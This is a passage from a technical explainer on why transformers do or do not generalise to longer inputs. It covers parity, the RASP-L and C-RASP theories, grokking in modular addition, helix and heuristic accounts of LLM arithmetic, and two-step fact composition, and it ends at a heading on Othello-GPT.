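A person can find the parity by reading from left to right and switching between "odd" and "even" at every 1. A transformer processes all the positions in parallel. If an attention operation gives them equal weight, it computes the fraction of 1s, which is 0.6 for the short string and 0.7 for the longer one. For majority, the network only has to compare this fraction with 0.5, whatever the length. The fraction alone doesn't determine parity, because 0.6 is three 1s in a string of five, which is odd, but six 1s in a string of ten, which is even. In a string of 1,000 bits, changing one bit reverses the parity but changes the fraction by only 0.001.

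Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. On majority, their best models scored above 90 at every size, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect accuracy). The transformers failed on parity, even on short strings. In a separate experiment with eight-bit strings, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs, although only 256 such strings exist.

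*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers an explanation. It shows that when flipping almost any input bit changes the answer, the weights that compute the function correctly lie in a very narrow valley of the loss, where even slight changes to them cause errors once the strings are long enough. Gradient descent tends to end up in wider valleys, so a transformer that computes parity correctly on longer inputs can exist even if training is unlikely to find it.

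### What goes wrong as inputs grow

Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position. If no training string has more than 50 tokens, training never adjusts the vector for position 60, so the network receives an essentially arbitrary input there. Experimenters can avoid this by placing short strings at random offsets in a longer window, so that every vector gets some training. They can also encode the distances between tokens, or leave out position vectors. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine schemes and found none that worked for every task.

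Even well-trained position vectors don't let a network count places exactly. Copying a string is easy if all its symbols differ, because the network can look in the original string for the symbol it has just written, then write the one that follows. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained models on such strings of up to 40 symbols, and the models copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two different symbols, that method no longer identified the right place, and the models failed on longer strings.

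Another problem comes from the attention formula. Suppose the token that matters has a score 5 points higher than every other token. Among n tokens its weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1),

which is 0.94 for 10 tokens, 0.60 for 100 and 0.13 for 1,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this is unavoidable: if the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Majority survives because it needs an even average anyway, but a task that depends on one token does not.

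Multiplying the scores by ln n solves the problem in principle. A token that leads the others by 2 points then gets a weight of n²/(n² + n − 1), which is 0.92 for 10 tokens and 0.999 for 1,000. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) varied the temperature, a number that divides the scores, so lowering it makes attention sharper. The best fixed temperature for tables of 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards. A temperature that fell as the input grew gave right answers at every size tested, up to 364 cards. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead replaces the exponential formula with one that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

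A network's depth also limits how far it can extend a rule. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a rule whose steps must be done in order will need more steps than the network has layers once the input is long enough. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that, for transformers with limited numerical precision, each added layer makes some new problem solvable. In its experiments, the theory closely predicted the depth networks needed. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes networks that reuse the same layers, with more repetitions for harder inputs. These networks extended parity, addition and copying to longer inputs better than the baselines did. Having a model write down its intermediate steps can also help, because it too allows more steps in sequence.

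The number of loops a task needs depends on the method. On a road map, a network that doubles its reach with every loop covers routes of 2ᴸ roads in L loops, according to *Attention at Absolute Zero*, but depth-first search (following one road to its end before trying the next) cannot be sped up this way.

### RASP-L and a conjecture about simple programs

These problems explain particular failures, but knowing them doesn't let us predict on which tasks a transformer will generalise to longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict this, starting from RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. A RASP program is a fixed list of operations on whole sequences. It has no loops, and it moves information between positions only as attention would.

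Their restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a network could represent but would struggle to learn. Numbers are small integers. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it may not do arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. The conjecture is that a transformer trained until it fits its data is likely to generalise to longer inputs if:

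1. One transformer can compute the right next token at every length.
2. The task has a simple program in RASP-L.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and fails elsewhere.

The third condition rules out cases like the counter and the lookup table, where more than one solution fits the data. One task was to count from one number to another, so that "2 5" gives "2 3 4 5". Models trained on sequences of up to 60 or more tokens were nearly perfect at 150 tokens. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise at all.

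Models handled longer inputs well on four tasks that have short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying distinct symbols. They did poorly on parity, addition and copying with repeats, for which Zhou and colleagues could find no simple programs. On parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training.

The match on seven tasks is suggestive, but Zhou and colleagues also put the conjecture to a harder test by using it to improve addition. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the last column. They reversed the answer and labelled the digits, turning 54 + 37 = 91 into "a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9". The labels mark which digits belong together, and the reversed order makes each carry available before the network writes the digit that depends on it. After training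 on numbers of more than 40 digits, most runs solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries.

When the answer was written in its usual order, the models did not generalise to those sums with the labels alone. They did generalise when the training data contained carries of every length, as expected from the third condition.

One weakness of the conjecture is that training may not find a program just because a transformer can express it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a small transformer might find a short program by chance, but that a large one starts out mixing many computations chaotically, so even a short program may be hard to learn. RASP-L also lacks a complete formal definition, so researchers who fail to find a program for parity cannot prove that none exists.

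### C-RASP: programs that count

*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced C-RASP, a more precisely defined language whose main operation is counting. At position i, a program can count how many positions up to i satisfy some condition. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no answers with "and" and "not". This program computes majority:

- ones(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i where the bit is 1
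- zeros(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i where the bit is 0
- answer(i) = [zeros(i) + 1 ≤ ones(i)]

For 10110, the count of 1s runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and the count of 0s runs 0, 1, 1, 1, 2. The last line checks whether 2 + 1 ≤ 3, which is true, so the answer is yes. For the ten-bit string, it checks whether 3 + 1 ≤ 7. The counter for walks on the line can be written the same way because it also only compares counts.

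Parity has no such program. C-RASP can check whether the number of 1s equals 1, 3 or 5, but it has no operation for the remainder after division by two. A program with finitely many lines can list only finitely many odd numbers, so it misses larger ones. A full proof must also rule out more complex combinations of counts, and *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives one. The proof holds even for a version of C-RASP in which programs can check nearby positions and repeating patterns of positions. That version can tell whether a string of a's has even length by checking whether the last position is even, but the position of the last bit doesn't determine how many 1s came before it.

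Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers all transformers that give the right output on every input up to length n/2, and picks one with nearly the lowest complexity penalty. The penalty increases with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the attention between distant positions. If a single idealised transformer with restricted use of positions can compute the task at all lengths, then once n is large enough, the transformer the learner picks will be right on every input up to length n.

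The proof works by elimination. A limit on the penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner drops it once the training inputs include that length.

Every program in Huang and colleagues' version of C-RASP translates into such an idealised transformer, so the guarantee covers every task that has a program. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as transformers generalising on exactly the languages C-RASP defines. But Huang and colleagues prove the equivalence only for their idealised transformers, and they have not shown that each of those has a C-RASP program. For a task that no idealised transformer can perform, the theorem implies that the penalty must keep growing with length, but it doesn't strictly rule out success between n/2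 and n.

The idealised transformers can't copy arbitrary strings or add numbers correctly at all lengths. If we cut an input of length 2N in half, all the information about the first half that the network uses to process the second fits into about C log N bits, where C depends on the network. This is enough to store a few counts, but storing an arbitrary string of N bits takes N bits.

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They used 17 simple languages, finding C-RASP programs for 13 and proving that none exist for the other four. The transformers handled the longer strings in the 13 languages but failed in the other four. One of those four is easy to describe. It consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b. A recurrent network can remember that letter, but a C-RASP program,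 which works by counting letters, cannot tell whether a or b came last if any number of e's may follow.

### How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues prove that a sufficient training length exists, but not what it is. Yang and colleagues ask whether it can be computed. For the set of languages that have a program below a given size, the length complexity is the smallest length such that any two of the languages differ on some string no longer than that. A learner that had seen the correct answers for all strings up to this length would not need longer examples.

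For C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute an upper bound on this length, even for programs of depth two. The proof represents whole-number equations with counts. The string patterns can force one count to equal the product of two others, so for any such equation there is a program that accepts some string only if the equation has a solution. If we could compute a bound, we could decide whether a solution exists by checking all strings up to that length, but a 1970 proof showed that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. The same result applies to transformers that round numbers outside attention but not inside it.

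If a transformer also rounds inside attention, a bound does exist, and it is exponential in the network's size. Such transformers correspond to the "positive" part of C-RASP, which can count only up to a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues show that an exponential length is sometimes necessary. For example, a program can specify "exactly 1,000,000 a's" in about 20 bits, but the only string it accepts is a million letters long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gets a polynomial bound by measuring strings in a compressed form, where long repetitions take up little space.

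These are worst-case results, and the uncomputable bound does not imply that any particular task is hard. Short training strings are enough to learn majority if we know that the program has depth one and small constants. The exponential bound does not apply to majority, one of the tasks on which transformers generalise best, because the programs it covers count only up to a threshold and so cannot compute majority.

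*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies how the number of training strings, N, trades off against their maximum length, K. Its transformers also round inside attention, so as they read a string they move along a chain of internal states and never return to an earlier one. For example, if the task is to report whether all the letters of an alphabet have appeared, the network's state can record more letters as it reads, but never fewer.

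Let s be the number of letters in the alphabet and C a bound on the length of the longest chain. With high probability, the error on longer strings is at most

(s / (s − 1)) · B / (N · a(K)), where a(K) = Pr[Binomial(K, 1/s) ≥ C].

B grows with the size of the networks and the confidence required. a(K) is a lower bound on the chance that a random string reaches the end of the chain, and only such strings show how the rule behaves in the long run. With two letters and C = 10, a(10) is 1/1,024 and a(20) is about 0.59, so doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. In general, increasing the length from C to sC cuts this number by a factor of at least sᶜ/2, which is why Henry and colleagues say that using longer strings can be exponentially more efficient than using more of them.

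The alphabet task helps explain this. A random string of 15 letters from a 15-letter alphabet has about a three-in-a-million chance of containing every letter, so almost every training example of that length has the same answer. At length 75, about 92% of strings contain all 15. Beyond that, longer strings add little, so it is better to add more examples.

Henry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained ordinary transformers on three families of tasks and tested them at five times the training length. But they kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so the experiments exclude failures like those seen with parity. The formula's constants are also too large to give a realistic training length for an actual model.

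### Seven theories on the same tasks

C-RASP is one of several theories about what transformers can do. Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven of these theories predict for a common set of tasks, then trained transformers on those tasks. A task counted as a success if any of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, each with five runs, stayed above 90% up to size 256.

C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of the 16 results on length generalisation. The next best score was 10, for a theory in which each attention head selects a single token. But models failed on ten of the 16 tasks, so predicting failure on every task would also have scored 10. A theory based on how strongly the output depends on single bits was correct on five of the six tasks it covers.

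C-RASP's predictions were wrong for three tasks. One was to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and report what followed it. C-RASP predicts failure, but five of the 27 combinations succeeded. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the theory lacks content-dependent attention. However, they tested the plain version of C-RASP, and Huang and colleagues had found programs for similar tasks in the version that can look at the preceding position. The successful combinations used relative position encodings, which fits that version.

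In the other two errors, C-RASP predicted success but the transformers failed. In these tasks the network reads a string of brackets nested at most four deep, and C-RASP predicts success because a program only has to keep track of the depth. With one kind of bracket, the task is almost the same as the walk on the line. An opening bracket is a move to the right, a closing bracket is a move to the left, and depths 0 to 4 are the five positions. The transformers learned the task at every length they were trained on but did not generalise to size 256, so they had learned something other than the short program that is correct at all lengths.

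When nesting could be arbitrarily deep, one run with no position encoding succeeded. C-RASP predicts this too. A single success among so many runs is evidence that training can find the rule, but not that it usually does.

Without written reasoning, the five pretrained language models that Altabaa and colleagues tested failed at the majority task on 128-bit inputs, although small transformers trained for the task handled that length well. Theories of the architecture alone evidently don't predict what a model has learned from text.

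### When longer training makes extrapolation worse

Huang and colleagues' learner is given every string up to a set length and picks nearly the simplest network that fits them all. Ordinary training uses only a sample of them, changes the weights step by step and stops when the developer decides. As a result, it can miss a solution that works on longer inputs or fail to fit the data at all, as the results on brackets and parity show. How long training lasts also matters.

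In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million parameters on stretches of about 2,000 tokens. They tested the models on 4,000 to 8,000 tokens with RULER, a set of tasks that includes finding information in long texts. With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, performance on these longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined until the ability was gone. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher, but the score fell to almost half that peak by the end of training.

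The researchers describe this as overfitting to the training length. The finding fits poorly with the idealised account, in which a preference for small weights helps guarantee generalisation. Huang and colleagues' penalty differs in that it also discourages attention between distant positions, but a general preference for simple networks is clearly not enough. Longer training isn't always harmful, though. It improved accuracy on longer inputs in Csordás and colleagues' experiments on PCFG SET.

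Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, helped when Vasylenko and colleagues applied it after a normalisation step. It usually comes before that step, which then rescales the remaining values and so gives the next layer different averages in training and in use. The researchers tried the change on SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, which they had modified so that some layers attend only to the most recent 4,000 tokens.

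| Further training of SmolLM3 at 4,000 tokens | Planted item, 8,000 tokens | Planted item, 256,000 tokens | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 0.0 |
| Dropout in the usual place | 82.2 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.1 | 25.5 |

The model found a planted item in a text 64 times longer than any in this training, which is striking, but the task is simple retrieval. On the broader RULER tests, accuracy still fell steeply as texts got longer, and the model lost about nine points at the length it was trained on. None of these tests measures whether a transformer can carry out a rule such as addition over more steps, so it is not known whether better-placed dropout would help with that.

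## Shortcuts, heuristics and learned algorithms

When a transformer fails on longer inputs, it has evidently learned something other than the rule, but the failure alone doesn't show what. In several cases, researchers have examined the network and worked out how it gets its answers.

### Four kinds of computation

Take addition on a 12-hour clock, with the hours numbered 0 to 11, so that 9 + 7 = 4. A network could get its training sums right in four ways:

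- It could memorise each sum with its answer.
- It could use a shortcut, a computation that works on the training distribution and fails on some valid inputs outside it. If no training sum went past 11, ordinary addition would be such a shortcut.
- It could combine heuristics, simple rules that each cover only part of the domain. One might be that two odd hours add up to an even hour.
- It could follow an algorithm, a procedure that is right for every valid input. For example, it could add the two numbers and subtract 12 if the total is more than 11.

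Each of these leads us to expect different errors on new sums.

| Computation | Answer to 9 + 7, if the sum is new | Errors on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised cases | Could be any hour | On any sum missing from memory, however easy |
| Shortcut | 16 | Wherever the shortcut and the rule disagree, always in the same way |
| Heuristics | 4, or perhaps another even hour | Near misses that have some properties of the right answer |
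| Algorithm | 4 | None in principle, but slips may become more common as the steps increase |

One network can contain several of these at once, and two different computations can produce similar errors, so error patterns are only clues.

### Modular addition: from memorising to rotating

The best-understood example of a learned algorithm is addition on a clock with 113 hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network quickly got all the training sums right, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

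The trained network treats each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers becomes rotating around a circle. It represents an angle by its sine and cosine and combines two angles using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 7 is 210°. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The angle with that sine and cosine is 120°, which is 4 hours.

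The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is right. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a single circle is imprecise because the neighbours of the right answer also score highly. In the example, 3 and 5 score 0.87. The network solves this by repeating the calculation at several frequencies and adding the scores. With k = 1 and k = 5 on the 12-hour clock, the right answer scores 2 and no other hour scores more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about −2.

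To check this account, the researchers kept only the five frequencies in the network's output scores, and the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the directions that carry the five sines and cosines, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

They also tracked how the circuit developed, and found that it formed gradually even though test accuracy rose suddenly. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. The rotation circuit then formed until about pass 9,400, while test performance hardly changed. After that, the network lost what it had memorised, and test accuracy jumped.

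Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both memorising and rotating fit the training sums, but rotating does so with smaller weights. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or another such penalty it didn't happen in their networks. But according to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), networks can grok without any such penalty if the dataset is large enough. In borderline cases without weight decay, grokking sometimes begins and then stops, because rounding errors make the training signal from many examples zero.

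*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar solution for modular multiplication, in which a one-layer transformer multiplies modulo 113 by converting the problem into addition of exponents. For example, the successive powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The regularities are in the exponents, but earlier researchers had looked for them in the numbers themselves, so they thought multiplication required a less orderly algorithm.

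### Ordinary arithmetic: many rules or one helix?

These small networks performed only modular arithmetic, whereas language models learn ordinary arithmetic from general text. Two studies of how language models do arithmetic seem to conflict.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each raises the score of 158 only a little, but together they make it the top answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

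About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on a given operation, and 91% of these neurons fitted a recognisable heuristic. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. When the model made a mistake, its neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. The cause was not a shortage of heuristics, since problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right.

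In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually during training. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, so the process looks quite different from grokking.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. They found that the models represent a number a as a point on a generalised helix:

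helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …), with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

C is a matrix that maps these values into the model's activations. The first entry grows steadily with the number, while the others repeat. The entries with period 10 depend only on the last digit, and those with period 2 depend only on whether the number is even. 37 and 137 have the same values at all four periods, so only the first entry distinguishes them.

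In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for a and b to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number and inserted the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's real activations and 3.1 when they inserted a fitted polynomial curve.

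The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the period-2 part of the helix for a + b will respond to every even sum, so anyone examining it alone would label it an "even answer" heuristic. A neuron that reads the steadily growing part could look like a heuristic for results in a certain range. We would therefore expect to find roughly such a list of heuristics by inspecting a helix-based system one neuron at a time.

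They do disagree about whether the model forms the sum as a whole before choosing an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that GPT-J does. However, they could not establish how it builds the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, and that step might consist of many partial rules. They also accept that rotation may be only one of several methods, particularly in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum has a weaker effect. On integer division and two other tasks, the helix explained the activations less well than a standard statistical summary did. Nikankin and colleagues covered all four operations, so their account may describe those cases better.

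*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also tries to connect the two views, by following multi-digit addition through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B. The answer may differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that in models trained on addition from scratch, how text is split into tokens determines whether periodic number representations appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations vary with the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

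Multiplication errors give some further evidence. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 problems to answer without writing out any working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit still had the right parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one, which suggests faulty carrying.

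We would expect this kind of near miss if a model computes the size of an answer and whether its digits are odd or even separately from the exact digits. But Bolton and colleagues didn't examine the model's activations, and the parity effect was absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested. Those models were also much less accurate, so they may have been close to guessing on the harder problems.

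### Shortcuts to automata

An automaton is a system with a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them, qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ), where qₜ is the state and σₜ is the input at step t. The walker on the line is an automaton. The obvious way to simulate an automaton is to update its state after every input, but a transformer with a few layers can't make a hundred such updates in a row.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows how a transformer can simulate T steps of an automaton with far fewer than T layers, and calls such a network a "shortcut". The network can be right on every input of length T, so it is not necessarily a shortcut in the sense of the table above.

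The trick is to combine moves instead of tracking states. Take a line of three positions where a walker who tries to step off the end stays put. Each move can be written as a list of where it takes a walker from positions 1, 2 and 3:

1. Right is (2, 3, 3) and left is (1, 1, 2).
2. "Right, right" is therefore (3, 3, 3), and "left, right" is (2, 2, 3).
3. Combining these two gives (3, 3, 3) for all four moves, so the walker ends at position 3 from any start.

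The network can compute the two pairs in step 2 at the same time. Each round doubles the number of moves covered, so 100 moves need only seven rounds. This works for every automaton, and many need fewer layers. For a line with walls, two layers are enough in principle, however long the walk. The network finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds up the moves since then. In a trained network, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out the most recent wall.

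In one experiment, transformers were trained on 19 automata using random sequences of 100 inputs, with the correct state supplied after every input. On new sequences from the same source, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every automaton. There are far too many possible sequences to memorise, so the networks had learned something general.

Accuracy then fell when the researchers changed the mix of inputs or made the sequences longer. Parity shows how this can happen. After attention counts the 1s, a later part of the network must convert the count to "odd" or "even", and it may learn this separately for each count. In a random string of 100 bits, a count of 80 almost never occurs, so the network has no chance to learn that 80 is even. The method is valid, but the network has learned only part of it, so it fails on unusual strings much as a shortcut in the ordinary sense would.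 A recurrent network, which stores only "odd" or "even", kept perfect accuracy in the same tests, as did transformers trained to write down each state and attend mostly to recent ones.

Models trained on the same task can also learn different methods. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies models that track how a set of objects has been rearranged. Some learned to combine groups of moves, as in the example above. Others first computed whether the overall rearrangement was odd or even, which narrows the possibilities, and then computed the rest. The models that combined moves tended to generalise better.

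### Multiplication and familiar subproblems

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) argued that language models solve multi-step problems by matching parts of them to training examples. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Bolton and colleagues point out that commercial models have since improved at arithmetic and often use tools for large calculations.

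The researchers broke each problem into a graph of small steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are to multiply 7 × 9 to get 63, write 3 and carry 6, multiply 7 × 4 to get 28, and add the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in training but failed on larger ones, even when they trained it to write out every step. They continued training for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, but the model didn't grok, and its performance on the larger problems didn't improve.

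Three of their findings suggest partial rules and familiar cases. First, the steps needed for a test problem had appeared more often in training when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. Second, models often got the first and last digits right in otherwise wrong answers. The researchers had predicted this by measuring how much an input X reveals about an output digit Y:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

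where H is the uncertainty. The value is 1 if X determines Y completely, and 0 if it reveals nothing. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can always get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. Third, in multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. The model can't have reached those answers by following its own working correctly.

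The first finding is only a correlation, and the steps that recur most often could also be the easiest ones for any method, such as those involving zeros. Dziri and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that errors accumulate. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong and mistakes are never corrected, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same applies to a person doing long multiplication carefully by hand, so accumulating errors do not show that a model lacks an algorithm.

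Later work attributes the problem to the training procedure and the format rather than to a fixed limit of transformers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a model that learned multi-digit multiplication after being trained to carry out the intermediate steps internally. The model had learned which distant digits affect each digit of the answer, and the paper concludes that standard training doesn't encourage a model to find these connections. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits are far apart only because we write the problem on one line. On a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

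### Two-step facts and where a network stores them

If Ann's teacher is Bill and Bill's home town is Rome, then the home town of Ann's teacher is Rome. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether a transformer can draw this kind of conclusion without writing down the middle step. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts, along with many two-step facts built from only 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

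The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of new two-step facts right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it was almost perfect on new combinations of the facts in the 95% group. It still scored zero on combinations of facts from the other 5% after two million steps.

This happens because the layers run in order. The lower layers look up the first fact and find Bill. The upper layers then have to look up Bill's home town, so they need their own copy of that fact. Training gives them a copy only if the fact has served as the second step in some training example, and facts from the 5% group never did.

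This also explains why the network grokked. If the training data has nine two-step facts for every single fact, memorising everything takes ten entries per single fact, while the two-stage method takes at most two. Weight decay favours the method that stores less. Wang and colleagues found that grokking was faster with more weight decay or a higher proportion of two-step facts, but not with more data in the same proportions.

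In a comparison task, the network learned people's ages and then had to report which of two people was younger. This time it also succeeded with people who had never appeared in a training comparison. Its lower layers can look up both ages at the same time, so it needs only one copy of each fact, and its upper layers only have to compare the two values.

On a harder comparison task, the trained transformer scored 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the relevant facts in the prompt, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%; guessing would score 33.3%. Both models are now well out of date, but the contrast between composition and comparison doesn't depend on them.

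Later experiments support the explanation for composition. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) removed certain facts from the second step of all the training examples, and the model failed on new questions that needed them there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two steps separately. The model eventually succeeded if only the first fact came from the group shown on its own in training, but never if the second fact did.

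They add that with a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output. When they made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, the network could use the same stored facts in both steps, and it generalised to every combination. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that a minimal addition to the training data also makes two-step composition work for such facts, though the model still tends to go straight from the question to the answer instead of through the middle step. The paper suggests that ordinary pretraining already gives large language models something similar to this addition.

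The original network is hard to place in the four-way scheme. It had a general procedure for combining facts, which worked on thousands of new pairs. But the procedure could access only some of the facts the network had stored, and the network made errors on exactly the facts that the procedure could not access.

### When heuristics cover everything

Heuristics usually fail on some valid inputs. If a network has many partial rules that together give the right answer on every valid input, has it learned an algorithm?

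Two sets of simple rules can together do addition on a 12-hour clock. One set uses only remainders after division by 3, and the other uses only remainders after division by 4. For 9 + 7, the remainders by 3 are 0 and 1, so the answer must have remainder 1, which leaves 1, 4, 7 and 10. The remainders by 4 are 1 and 3, so the answer must be divisible by 4, which leaves 0, 4 and 8. Only 4 is on both lists, so it is the answer. No single rule can determine an answer, but the 9 rules in the first set and the 16 in the second together answer all 144 sums correctly. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that exactly one hour is always on both lists.

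Trained networks seem to do something like this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that each neuron responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the network finds the answer where several such sets overlap. The paper argues that this describes both the rotation method and a rival method that other researchers had found in similar networks. If so, the same network can be accurately described as rotating a circle or as combining partial rules, and heuristics in individual neurons don't rule out an algorithm in the network as a whole.

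What matters is why the rules cover everything. The 25 clock rules do so because of how they fit together. A patchwork of local rules might also be complete, but only because the training data happened to include every part of the domain. On a small, fixed domain, the two could give identical answers, but there are at least three ways to tell them apart:

- Leave part of the domain out of training. The clock rules will still cover it if each rule is needed somewhere else, whereas the patchwork will have a hole.
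- Disable some of the rules. Without the rules for division by 4, the clock system would answer 9 + 7 with 1, 4, 7 or 10, so its errors would always be multiples of 3. Damage to a patchwork would affect only the inputs that the missing rules covered.
- Enlarge the domain and train again. A 60-hour clock has 3,600 sums, but remainders by 3, 4 and 5 need only 50 rules. A patchwork would need many more.

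By this standard, a complete set of heuristics counts as an algorithm if its rules fit together in a way that guarantees the right answer; otherwise it is closer to a lookup table. The heuristics in Llama3-8B are incomplete, since the model makes mistakes even on problems within the range they cover. A complete set is more plausible in a board game, where the board has a fixed size, and Nikankin and colleagues suggest that heuristics would be enough there to predict legal moves reliably.

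## Board states inside models of Othello and chess

Such rules are easier to look for in a board game than in ordinary text, because a short program can compute the exact position and the legal moves after any sequence of play. The model receives only the list of moves, so if its activations contain the position, the model must have computed that position from the moves. Systems such as AlphaZero are less useful here, because their designers built in the board and the rules.

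### Othello-GPT

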